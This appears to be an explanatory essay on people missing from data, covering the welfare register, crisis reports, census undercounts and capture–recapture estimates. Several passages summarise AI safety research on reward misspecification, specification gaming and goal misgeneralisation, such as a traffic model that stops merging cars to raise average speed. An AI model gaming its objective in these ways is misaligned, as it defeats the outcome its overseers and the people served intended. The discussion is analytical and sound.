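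The correction would also adjust the estimates in the wrong direction. Its formula sets a neighbourhood's chance of reporting at 1 minus the share of complaints that are repeats, so more repeats mean a lower estimated chance, whereas Liu and colleagues' reasoning implies a higher one. In the storm example, Riverside sent 240 reports, two-thirds of them repeats, so the formula gives it a reporting chance of one-third and an estimated 720 incidents. Hillside sent 30 reports, one-third of them repeats, so it gets a chance of two-thirds and an estimated 45 incidents. The true figures in the example are about 81 and 32, so the correction would greatly exaggerate the needs of the neighbourhood that already reports more.

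Aldridge and colleagues call their systems prototypes, and their housing complaint model failed on data from a year not in its training data. For now, the 4–7% figure is weak evidence about how much a working city department would give up for fairness.

### When to check a silent area

In an emergency, people can die while responders wait for complete data. Each genuine call comes from someone who needs help, and answering it is right even if other people could not call. This is a good reason to act on partial reports, but not to assume that areas with no calls are safe. A city can often check those areas without leaving callers waiting long.

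Suppose a city has 10 crews, each able to help one household an hour, and 40 households have called. If every crew answers calls, the crews finish in 4 hours. If one crew spends the first hour checking a silent neighbourhood, the callers wait a total of 4 hours longer. Now suppose 10 households in that neighbourhood need help and nobody would otherwise find out for a day. Even if they join the back of the queue, the check saves them a total of about 200 hours of waiting. The check is therefore worth making if the chance of finding them is above 2% (4 / 200).

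The threshold rises when callers are in more immediate danger. If an hour's delay does 20 times as much harm to a caller as to a household in the silent area, the chance has to be above 40%. Crews pulling people out of floodwater should usually keep going, while crews clearing roads or delivering supplies can spare someone to check the silent area.

Silence is more worrying when people may have been unable to call. Suppose forecasts and flood maps give a neighbourhood a 50% chance of serious damage. If its phones work and residents normally report problems, there might be only a 1% chance of hearing nothing after serious damage, so silence lowers the chance of damage to about 1%. If the power is out and the chance of hearing nothing is 60%, silence lowers it only to about 38%. Under the 2% threshold, the city should check the neighbourhood in the second case but not in the first.

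A city can prepare for this before a storm by estimating how quickly each area normally reports and noting which ones depend on a single phone mast or power line. For less urgent work, Liu and colleagues suggest ranking similar incidents by when they probably occurred instead of when someone reported them. If a hazardous tree in Queens and one in Manhattan are both reported this morning, the one in Queens has probably been dangerous for about two days longer, so it should come first. They also propose sending inspectors to areas that report slowly, and New York's parks department was considering both ideas. Changing the order helps only people whose problem is eventually reported, but inspectors can also find trees that nobody reports.

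## Is leaving out the beneficiaries a specification failure?

A *specification failure* occurs when the objective as written differs from the one intended, so that a system that optimised it perfectly would still go wrong. In the hypothetical district, the welfare office asked for the poor households on its register and found 90% of them. If that request was itself the mistake, a better model would not bring help to any of the 60 poor households off the register. But if the request was sound and only the data were lacking, the office could keep its goal and collect more data.

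*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts machine learning accidents by where the design went wrong. In one class, the designer writes down the wrong objective and gets harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In another, the objective is right but the system learns from "insufficient or poorly curated training data". A register that leaves out beneficiaries looks a lot like poorly curated data, which counts against calling the omission a specification failure.

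*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) compares three levels of specification. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, the *design specification* is what the designer builds into the system, and the *revealed specification* is what the system actually does. In the district, the ideal is to pay all 200 poor households. The design ranks the households on the register by predicted spending, and the result is that 74 poor households get nothing. The dispute is over whether the design differs from the ideal or is only a poor attempt at it.

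### Failures that look similar

A system can go wrong even when its objective is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a software agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, it learned to follow a bot in the same simulated world that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points. Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The scoring rule was correct throughout, and anyone watching would have noticed the falling score. The welfare office cannot detect its problem from its 90% figure, because the calculation leaves out unregistered households.

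Measurement can also fail. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a *construct*, such as need or income, from its *operationalisation*, the procedure that turns it into a number. A ruler's random errors average out over many readings, but some measurement errors do not. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's income over a one-month window, so someone paid £1,000 a month, on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. That claimant was in the data, but with the wrong income. Measurement error becomes a specification failure when designers make the wrong number the system's target, as they did with hospital costs.

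An institution may also never have meant to serve the group. Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is indifferent to that harm. If a lender wants only profit and its model refuses poor applicants, the model may be working as the lender intended.

Researchers disagree about where incomplete data belong in this scheme. Rudner and Toner describe a hiring tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". They call this misspecification because the tool looked for people like past recruits instead of good candidates, though one could equally blame the data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats an *underspecified* objective, one that several goals would satisfy on the training data, as a source of misgeneralisation,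 whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists under-specification as a common cause of misspecification. For an organisation deciding what to do, asking what would have to change to fix the failure is more useful than classifying it.

### The argument

The case for calling the omission a specification failure has three premises:

1. The intended objective covers everyone in need.
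2. The written objective averages the loss over recorded people only. (*Loss* is a number for how badly a system does, here the share of poor households it misses.)
3. A system that optimised the written objective perfectly would still fail the unrecorded people.

If all three are true, the objective is misspecified by the standard of Amodei and colleagues. Let m be the share of intended beneficiaries who are missing from the data. Then

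total loss = (1 − m) × loss on the seen + m × loss on the unseen.

In the district m is 0.3, the model misses 10% of the poor households it sees, and the programme misses all of those it does not see. The total is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37, which is the true exclusion error. But training uses a different sum:

training loss = 1 × loss on the seen + 0 × loss on the unseen.

The second term has a weight of zero, so nothing that happens to the 60 households can change the training loss. A perfect model would reduce the training loss to 0 and leave the total at 0.30.

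*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on language models, has a similar structure. It defines the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part, and proves that the best behaviour under the training reward is not the best under the true reward. This holds only if the missing part would favour a different choice. For people missing from the data, it often would when money or staff are limited, because whatever goes to recorded people is unavailable to them.

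*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) has the closest categories in the published research. It divides faulty objectives into three types, which correspond roughly to groups that are rare, badly measured or absent.

| Type of fault | What is wrong | Parallel among people |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The objective includes the right things in the wrong proportions | A group is rare in the data |
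| Ontological | The objective measures the right idea in the wrong way | The label records care received instead of need |
| Scope | The objective measures only part of the domain | A group is absent from the data |

Pan and colleagues give limits of time or space as examples of a restricted domain, but a restricted set of people fits the definition too. They imagine a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. In one of their simulations, the objective covered only speeds near a junction where cars merged, and performance on the true objective fell sharply as they trained larger models. This result shows that such harm is possible, but it is little evidence of how common the harm is, because this was the only scope fault among the nine faulty objectives they tested.

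### Whether a dataset is an objective

A statistician might reject the second premise, arguing that a dataset only estimates an objective. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) distinguishes the objective function from the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss on the data at hand, and the *true risk*, which the empirical risk approximates. On this view, the office always wanted a low loss across the whole district but had a bad estimate of that loss.

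The objection is right about random samples. It is also right about rare groups, because the office can weight their records to restore their proper share. But an incomplete register only lets the office estimate the loss among registered households, not the loss across the district.

How the office uses the figure also matters. Suppose staff propose registering the 60 missing households, and the model finds only half of them because they are harder to score. The number of poor households found rises from 126 to 156, but recall on the register falls from 90% to 78% (156 / 200). Managers who go by the reported figure would reject the proposal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification as a failure to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective, and here recall on the register reverses that order. If officials kept households off the register to protect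 their figure, they would be doing what the AI company DeepMind calls *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

If the office is only choosing between models for a fixed register, the model with the lowest training loss also has the lowest total loss, because the loss on people missing from the register is 1 whichever model it picks. The analyst's objective is therefore sound for that decision, but it is the wrong one for the office to use when choosing between registers, budgets or programmes.

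### Whether a model can serve people it never saw

The third premise is also open to doubt, because a model may work well for people who had no weight in its training. When Ceccon and colleagues removed a disadvantaged group from the training data, the gap in recall usually changed little. Learning about a group from other people can even be better than learning from faulty records of the group. After they changed a fifth of the group's positive labels to negative, six of eight comparisons showed a smaller gap when the group was left out than when it was included, although most of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

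Whether the premise is true depends on what happens to unseen people once the system is in use. If the programme never scores them, their loss is 1 however good the formula is. If someone later visits them and applies the formula, it may do well or badly, and the training data isn't enough to tell which. For example, a formula based on roof type and one based on phone ownership might be equally accurate for registered households but give different scores to an unregistered family with a good roof and no phone.

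Shah and colleagues give an example of this kind of failure and a fix for it. In a simple game, an agent gained points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games, which showed them a wider range of situations under the same scoring rule, did not have this problem. If scoring a wider range of households would fix the welfare model in the same way, its formula has a generalisation problem rather than a specification problem.

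### Whether the institution meant to serve them

Amodei and colleagues judge a system against what its designer had in mind, so the first premise fails if the designer's aim was narrower. Hospitals run care management programmes partly to save money. If saving money were their only aim, predicted cost would be a reasonable label. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses a broader standard, under which an AI system is misaligned whenever it acts on a reward that differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans". A lender's model could then be misaligned even if it did exactly what the lender wanted, provided applicants count as relevant humans. A law such as the Community Reinvestment Act can settle whether applicants count, but a bank's business plan probably won't.

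An organisation can also redefine its aim once it knows its results, for example by announcing that it only ever meant to serve the registered poor. Documents written before the results, such as a statute or a budget request, are better evidence of its aim, as is how it responds when it learns of a gap. An office that registers the 60 households after hearing about them probably had a data problem. If it hears about them and changes nothing, its working objective does not include them, even if its mission statement does.

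Togo's Novissi programme is a harder case because it paid people by phone, which excluded anyone without one. A government can want to help everyone and still accept a limit like this because the alternatives are slower or more dangerous. The limit constrains how the government pursues its objective, and it becomes a specification failure only if officials later treat the people they reached as everyone they meant to reach.

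### Two tests

Amodei and colleagues' phrase about perfect learning and infinite data suggests two tests for a failure. The *data test* is whether unlimited data from the same source would fix it, and the *optimisation test* is whether perfect optimisation of the written objective would.

| Field | Written objective | Data test | Optimisation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Find the poor households on the register | No, the same households stay off it | No, 60 of the 200 still get nothing |
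| Credit | Predict default among approved borrowers | No, rejected applicants still have no outcomes | Only if rejected applicants resemble approved ones with the same records |
| Medicine | Predict the cost of care | No, more bills repeat the same gap in access | No, a perfect forecast includes the gap |
| Crises | Deal with reported incidents | No, some incidents still go unreported | No, crews clear every reported tree and no others |

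The data test has the same result in all four fields, so none of these failures comes from having too few records of the usual kind. But a "no" on both tests does not prove that the objective is wrong, because the system could instead lack information that rewriting the objective would not supply.

In lending, the problem is mostly missing information. If a lender knew which applicants with little credit history would repay, it could approve them without changing its goal, and it would earn more. This fits Amodei and colleagues' category of correct objectives with poor data. The exception is an applicant whom the law expects the bank to serve at a loss.

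The medical case is the clearest specification failure of the four, although every patient in the study was in the data. Obermeyer and colleagues partly corrected the problem by training a model to predict illness instead of cost, using the same kind of records. Jacobs and Wallach call this fault a lack of *content validity*, meaning the measure does not fully capture what it is supposed to measure.

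In welfare and crisis response, both the objective and the data need to change. Rewriting the objective does not locate missing households or fallen trees, which requires new data. But as long as the written objective gives no weight to people missing from the data, money spent looking for them appears wasted. If the organisation meant to serve everyone, it is fair to call this omission a specification failure.

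### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that ignoring part of what matters can be worse than neutral. In their model, a person cares about several quantities and gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. The model assumes that:

- More of any quantity is better for the person.
- The quantities compete for limited resources, so that past some point more of one means less of another.
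- Each quantity has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The machine's score rises with every quantity in its objective, and it keeps improving that score as far as it can.

Their first theorem states that if the machine settles into a final state, every omitted quantity is at its floor. If an omitted quantity were still above its floor, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in its objective. This would raise its score, so the state could not have been final.

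One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A system designed to maximize only revenue and engagement would raise both to about 7.1 and cut the other two to zero, for a total of about 14. That is a loss if the starting total was 18 but a gain if it was 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that driving omitted quantities to their minimum values may not be a bad outcome.

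Their second theorem gives two conditions under which harm is guaranteed. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the lowest possible value of at least one omitted quantity must be low enough. Optimisation will then eventually push the person's overall welfare below any given level, whichever quantities the objective omits and whatever method the machine uses.

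### When the omitted quantities are people

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern features of the world that one person values. They can also apply to people if each feature is the amount of money one household receives. Suppose the district has $20,000 for its 200 poor households, and a machine divides it to do as much good as possible for the 140 on the register. The first theorem applies because the fixed budget meets the assumption about limited resources and no payment can fall below zero. The 60 unregistered households get nothing and the others get about $143 each, whereas an equal split would give every household $100.

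The guarantee of harm is harder to extend to this case, because a payment of zero leaves a household no worse off than if the programme did not exist. A new programme with new money can therefore neglect the 60 and still do good overall. The floor matters much more when the new system replaces help that people were already getting. Suppose all 200 households used to receive $100 and each has $200 of its own to spend. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of what a household has, as in the Bangladesh study, switching to the register takes about 2.3 times as much welfare from the 60 households as it gives to the other 140.

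The result also depends on competition for resources. Storm crews and places in a care programme are limited, so giving more to recorded people leaves less for others. But a lender with plenty of capital can approve two good applicants as easily as one, and a flood siren warns unregistered households along with registered ones. The theorem does not show that a prediction model will become as inaccurate as possible for a group missing from its training data. If one formula suits everyone, improving accuracy for recorded people does not reduce it for others.

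### Counting everyone with the wrong weights

Adding the missing people to the objective does not guarantee that they will be treated as intended, because an objective can include everything and still balance it badly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report that Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, criticised the earlier model for considering only objectives that leave something out.

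Cross and colleagues prove a theorem about that case. It uses the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which nobody can increase one quantity without reducing another. If some outcome on the frontier is bad by the intended standard, there is an objective that values every relevant quantity and still leads to an outcome at least that bad. In their example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it could still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

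When the district divides a fixed budget, every way of spending all the money is on the frontier, including giving all of it to one household. Suppose each dollar paid to a registered household counts as 1 in the objective and each dollar paid to an unregistered one counts as 0.9, however much either already has. The score is then highest when unregistered households get nothing. But if the value of a dollar falls with the cube of what a household has, as before, the same discount gives registered households about $103 and unregistered ones about $93. An objective with diminishing returns is therefore much safer when officials are unsure of the weights.

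The theorem shows only that such bad objectives exist. Cross and colleagues say nothing about how likely a designer or a training process is to arrive at one.

Pan and colleagues observed a similar trade-off in their traffic simulation. They told a system to maximise average speed, although the real aim was to shorten journeys. Smaller models let cars join the highway, but larger ones stopped the joining cars completely, which let the far more numerous cars already on the highway drive faster. This raised the average speed even though the average included the stopped cars.

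### What a corrected objective would state

A corrected objective for the district could read: "Minimise the share of poor households in the district that go without a payment, and count as missed any household that nobody has assessed." This defines the population without mentioning the register and names an outcome that officials can check with a survey. It also gives each unassessed household a loss of 1 until someone shows that it was not missed.

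With that rule, the formula for total loss counts finding people as an improvement, which the old objective did not. At the district's current figures, raising the model's recall on registered households by one percentage point lowers the total loss by 0.7 points. Moving one percent of all poor households from unseen to seen lowers it by 0.9 points, if the model works equally well for them.

The office needs an estimate of m from outside the register, and may only be able to place it between 0.2 and 0.4. The total loss is then between 28% and 46%. That range would be less satisfying to publish than a recall of 90%, but it would describe the whole district.

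Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting a person revise the objective at regular intervals. This can guarantee improvement, but the person in their model sees the full state of the world each time, including the quantities the machine ignores. A welfare office that reviews its programme using only its own register cannot see unregistered households, so regular revision would help them only if the office also surveyed people independently of the register.

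### Defaults for people without a score

A household without a score usually gets no payment, even if nobody decided that it shouldn't. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that when an AI system has too little information to answer, not answering is itself an action that the objective should govern. By the same reasoning, refusing unscored applicants to a welfare programme is a policy, and officials should choose or reject it deliberately.

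Some systems assume that an unknown case is average. This seemingly neutral default can help or harm people, depending on where the cut-off is. Jacobs and Wallach quote the documentation of EVAAS, a system that rates American teachers by their pupils' test scores and assumes that each teacher is average "until the weight of evidence pulls him or her above or below". This protects a new teacher from a very bad rating based on a few pupils. In a programme for the poorest fifth of households, the same assumption would exclude everyone without a score, because an average household doesn't qualify.

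Suppose 100 applicants to the district's programme have no score and 30 of them are poor. Each payment is $100, and a $4 visit reliably shows whether a household is poor.

| Default | Total cost | Poor households paid | Cost per poor household paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all 100 | $0 | 0 | None paid |
| Pay all 100 | $10,000 | 30 | $333 |
| Visit all 100 and pay the poor | $3,400 | 30 | $113 |

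Visiting first is cheaper than paying everyone unless more than 96% of unscored applicants are poor. Paying first may still be right in an emergency, when a week's delay could do more harm than some misdirected payments. Other fields need different rules for missing data because their errors have different consequences. An emergency patient with no medical history should get a prompt assessment instead of a low priority, because an unnecessary assessment takes a few minutes and a missed heart attack can be fatal. Approving every loan applicant with little credit history would be riskier, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the loan had been refused.

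These defaults help only people who apply or turn up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest another way to protect those who never do. They show that if a machine leaves every omitted quantity unchanged, and its objective values the other quantities correctly, any gain in its score is a real gain. They also warn that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Avoiding such effects can be easier with public services, because an office can protect a service without knowing who depends on it. If the district has a shop that sells subsidised rice to anyone who walks in, the office can keep it open at the same prices while it tests payments based on the register.

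## Estimating how many people a dataset has missed

To measure its failures across the whole district, the welfare office needs to know how many poor households are missing from its register, which the register doesn't show. The simplest way to estimate this is to take a count of the district's poor households from another source and subtract the number on the register.

### Subtracting records from a population count

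*Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) describes how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, estimates the number of adults with no credit record. The CFPB has an anonymised 2% sample of the records at one national credit bureau. Its researchers remove the records of people who have died or live outside the 50 states and Washington, D.C., along with suspected fragments of other people's files. They multiply the number of remaining records by 50 and subtract the result from the number of adults in Census Bureau data.

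In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 25.9 million adults, or 11.0%, had no credit record in 2010. Kambara and Luce lowered this estimate to 13.5 million, or 5.8%. The sample behind the first estimate had left out records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so people with such records were counted as having none. Another correction partly offset this one. The original study had counted people whose files held only lenders' inquiries as having a record, and counting them as having none would by itself have raised the estimate to 12.0%.

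The correction had a much smaller effect on the estimated share of adults without a credit score in 2010, which fell from 19.3% to 18.4%, because most of the newly found records were too old or contained too little information to produce a score.

For 2020, the estimate is 7.0 million people without a record, out of 258 million adults. This is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either one changes the estimate a lot. If the population figure were 1% too low, correcting it would raise the estimate to about 9.6 million, an increase of more than a third.

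### Checking a census with a second survey

The Census Bureau estimates its own omissions by surveying a sample of blocks again and matching the answers to census records. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) calls this *dual-system estimation*. The Census Bureau (2022) published these results for the 2020 census:

| Group | Net error in the census count |
|---|---|
| Asian | 2.62% too high |
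| Non-Hispanic White | 1.64% too high |
| Homeowners | 0.43% too high |
| Renters | 1.48% too low |
| Black | 3.30% too low |
| Hispanic | 4.99% too low |
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 5.64% too low |

The national count was an estimated 0.24% too low, or about 782,000 people, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But the Bureau also estimated that the census failed to count 18.8 million people correctly. Most of these omissions are offset in the national figure by about 7 million mistaken entries, mostly duplicates, and about 11 million people whose details the Bureau had filled in statistically. The total can therefore be nearly right even when particular groups are badly undercounted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census*, these surveys have found persistent undercounts of Black and Hispanic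 people, renters and young children since 1990.

The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Coverage Estimates From the Post-Enumeration Survey* (2022) puts the undercount in Arkansas at 5.04%, with a range of 1.40% to 8.68%, but notes that the survey cannot show why a state was undercounted. The survey's own frame excludes remote parts of Alaska and people in places such as nursing homes and college dormitories.

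### Estimating a total from two overlapping lists

Dual-system estimation is a form of *capture–recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals by catching some, marking them and seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in a later catch. Laplace used the idea to estimate the population of France in 1802, according to *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021).

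Suppose a city wants to know how many people are sleeping on its streets. A shelter has a list of 400 people and a street clinic has a list of 300, with 120 people on both.

| | On the clinic's list | Not on the clinic's list |
|---|---|---|
| On the shelter's list | 120 | 280 |
| Not on the shelter's list | 180 | Unknown |

The clinic's patients provide a test of how well the shelter's list covers the population. The shelter has listed 120 of the 300 patients, or 40%. If it has also listed 40% of everyone else, then its 400 names are 40% of the total, and the total is 1,000. In general,

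total = size of list 1 × size of list 2 / number on both,

which here is 400 × 300 / 120. The two lists contain 580 different people (400 + 300 − 120), so an estimated 420 are on neither.

Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, set out the assumptions behind this formula:

- Nobody joins or leaves the population between the two lists.
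- Everyone has the same chance of being on a given list, and that chance is above zero.
- Being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other.
- Analysts match the names without mistakes.

Even simple mistakes can matter. If misspelled names hid 20 of the 120 matches, the formula would give 1,200 people instead of 1,000.

Suppose another 200 people sleep in cars on the edge of the city, where neither the shelter nor the clinic reaches them. The true total is then 1,200. But the lists still have 400 and 300 names, with 120 on both, so the formula gives 1,000. Positivity fails for these 200 people, and no one could tell this from the lists.

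*Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* combines several lists of people killed during protests. It acknowledges that the lists may all have lacked the coverage on the ground needed to detect deaths in small towns or outlying regions.

The formula can also fail when everyone has some chance of being listed. Das and colleagues imagine two regions with equal populations. People in one region have a 90% chance of being on the first list and a 10% chance of being on the second, and in the other region the chances are reversed. If each region has 500 people, each list would have 500 names and only 90 people would be on both, so the formula would give about 2,778 people instead of 1,000. Applying the formula to each region separately gives the correct 500 for each. Analysts can make this correction for any characteristic that the lists record.

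The estimate is instead too low when the same people tend to be missing from both lists. If 500 people have an 80% chance of being on each list and another 500 have a 10% chance, each list will have 450 names, with 325 on both. The formula then gives 623 people instead of 1,000.

A similar problem may explain why two estimates of how many young children the 2020 census missed differ. The follow-up survey found that the census had missed 2.79% of children under five. The Census Bureau's other method, which estimates the population from births, deaths and migration, gave 5.4%. A household that leaves a baby off the census form may well leave the baby out of the survey too, but a birth certificate does not depend on what the household later reports.

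### Why a good fit does not settle the total

The table of people sleeping on the streets has one empty cell, and any number of people could be in it. If the two lists are related, the number on neither is

unseen = θ × (280 × 180) / 120 = θ × 420.

Here θ is an *odds ratio*, the odds that a clinic patient is on the shelter's list divided by the same odds for someone who is not a clinic patient. It is 1 if the lists are independent and above 1 if people on one list are more likely to be on the other.

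| θ | People on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 210 | 790 |
| 1 | 420 | 1,000 |
| 1.48 | 620 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,260 | 1,840 |

Every row matches the three known counts exactly. The third row is the case with 200 people sleeping in cars. Their absence from both lists has the same effect as a moderate link between the lists. The total has no upper limit because θ has none.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that adding more lists does not solve this problem. Three lists produce eight possible patterns of presence and absence, and analysts can count the people in every pattern except the eighth, absence from all three. To estimate that number, they need an *identifying assumption*, a rule that links the people on no list to the people on at least one. The data cannot test this rule,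 because two models with different rules can fit the data equally well and give totals that are arbitrarily far apart. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, call extrapolating to the unseen people "a hopeless task" without such an assumption.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use civilian deaths in Kosovo between March and June 1999 to illustrate the problem. Four organisations had compiled lists that together named 4,400 people. The American Bar Association's list had 1,528 names and Human Rights Watch's had 685, with 108 on both. If those two lists were independent, the estimated total would be about 9,691 (1,528 × 685 / 108). An earlier study of the same four lists had used a standard assumption called *no highest-order interaction*. With three lists, this means that any two lists are related in the same way among people on the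 third list as among people not on it. With four lists, it is a condition on ratios of odds ratios, which is hard to relate to how anyone collected the names. Under that assumption, the estimate is 16,941.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the two organisations interviewed refugees in similar places and did not try to include or avoid each other's witnesses. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns how people made the lists, but it is not conclusive. Human Rights Watch chose regions partly from reports of abuses, so it may have tended to find deaths that others were also likely to record. An odds ratio of 1.43 would raise the estimate to 12,942. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise analysts who cannot justify any identifying assumption not to publish an estimate.

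### People with almost no chance of being recorded

Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, study populations in which some people have a very small chance of being recorded. Suppose an analyst somehow knew each recorded person's chance p of appearing on at least one list. Each of them could then stand for 1/p people, so someone with a 50% chance would count as two. The expected squared error of the resulting total is

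N × (average of 1/p − 1),

where N is the true number of people. For 1,000 people who each have a 50% chance, the typical error is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. For 1,000 people who each have a 0.1% chance, it is about 1,000, as large as the group itself. The lists would contain one of these people on average, and 37% of the time they would contain none, in which case the estimate for the group would be zero.

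Real estimates are less accurate than this because analysts must also estimate p. If people's chances of appearing in the dataset are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared error is infinite.

Johndrow and colleagues propose estimating only the *observable population*, meaning people whose chance of being recorded is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the typical error for 1,000 such people is at most about 95 people. They also show that this estimate is often closer to the size of the whole population than a direct estimate is, because a consistent underestimate can have less error than an estimate that varies widely.

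Estimating the observable population is reasonable if the result is labeled as such. A city deciding how many beds its existing shelter needs may care mostly about people who might come to it. But if the city has promised to help everyone sleeping on the streets, the observable population leaves out those who are hardest to reach.

### Counting deaths in Gaza

Researchers often use these methods to count deaths that nobody recorded. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), for example, applies a related method to migrants who died at sea between 2014 and 2025. Such estimates are usually hard to check, but in Gaza a separate household survey allows a partial check.

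*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) estimates that injuries killed 64,260 people between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. The Gaza Ministry of Health counted 37,877, which implies that the official figure missed 41% of deaths. The estimate is based on three lists of the dead, drawn from the ministry's hospital records, the ministry's online survey, and obituaries on social media.

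Dulce Rubio and colleagues reanalysed the same lists and estimated 59,441 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 50,708 to 68,173. This is 57% more than the official count, though they describe it as about 26% more. By this estimate, the official count missed 36% of deaths.

Without duplicates, the lists named 29,271 people, so about half of the estimated deaths are extrapolation. The extrapolation relies on accurate matching and two assumptions. The first is that there is no highest-order interaction between the lists for people of the same sex and age group who died in the same month. The second is that ages and months of death are missing at random, given a person's sex and the lists they are on. The second matters mostly for people found only in obituaries, two-thirds of whom had no recorded age or month of death.

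Applying the simple two-list formula to each pair of lists shows how much the choice of assumption can matter.

| Pair of lists | Names on each | Names on both | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and online survey | 22,347 and 7,581 | 2,126 | 79,700 |
| Hospital and obituaries | 22,347 and 3,190 | 1,370 | 52,000 |
| Online survey and obituaries | 7,581 and 3,190 | 548 | 44,100 |

These estimates cannot all be right, so at least some of the pairs of lists are not independent. For example, if families were less likely to fill in the online survey when a hospital had already recorded the death, those two lists would overlap too little and the first estimate would be too high. If the families who filled in the survey were also more likely to post obituaries, the last estimate would be too low. Using all three lists allows for such links between pairs but still requires an assumption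 about the people on none of them.

The household survey does not use the ministry's lists. In *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) report interviews with 2,000 households, each of which listed everyone who had lived there before the war and what had happened to them. From these interviews they estimate 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's count for that longer period was 35% lower. This gap is close to the 36% and 41% from capture–recapture, which is good evidence that the assumptions about the lists were not badly wrong.

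Interviewers could not survey a household with no survivors, or one whose only survivors were under 16. Spagat and colleagues say nobody knows how many such households there are. When a whole family dies, there may also be fewer relatives to fill in an online form or post an obituary, so both methods could miss the same deaths. Interviewers also could not enter the north of Gaza or Rafah, so they relied on people displaced from those areas. Higher death rates among those who stayed could raise the estimate by 7% to 27%. The main figure treats all of the estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

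### What Good–Turing estimation covers

Another method uses a single source and asks how likely the next record is to show something new. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and it is known as *Good–Turing estimation*. The formula is

chance that the next record is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total records.

Suppose a city helpline has recorded the language of each of its 1,000 calls so far, and 30 languages have come up exactly once. The chance that the next call is in a language not yet recorded is about 30 / 1,000, or 3%.

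This works because a call removed at random can stand in for the next call. Its language would be missing from the other 999 calls only if it had come up once, which is true of 30 calls in 1,000. The method doesn't assume how many languages there are or how common each one is. Like the repeat reports of fallen trees in New York, it uses how often known cases recur to learn about unknown ones.

The 3% describes future calls to the helpline, not the city's residents. If speakers of some language have no phones, or have never heard of the helpline, they won't call, so their language isn't counted among the 30. Once every language in the records has appeared at least twice, the estimate falls to zero, however many such groups the city has. A low Good–Turing estimate therefore indicates that collecting more of the same records would reveal little new, but it can't show whether the source reaches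 everyone.

The formula also assumes that future calls will resemble past ones. If the city advertises the helpline in a new neighbourhood, the share of calls in new languages could be much higher than 3%.

### What outside information reveals an omission

All these methods need information from outside the original list, and different kinds of information reveal different things. Good–Turing estimation needs the least, but it can't detect people whom the list excludes.

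| Outside information | What it can reveal | Who may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| An independent total, such as a census or birth records | How many people the list lacks | People missing from the total as well |
| A second list of named people | Some of the people the list lacks, and an estimate of the rest | People with no chance of being on either list |
| Visits to a random sample of places | Who is missing, and roughly what share they make up | People who do not live in any of the places sampled |
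| The rules for getting onto the list | Which groups cannot appear on it | Groups excluded by something other than the rules |

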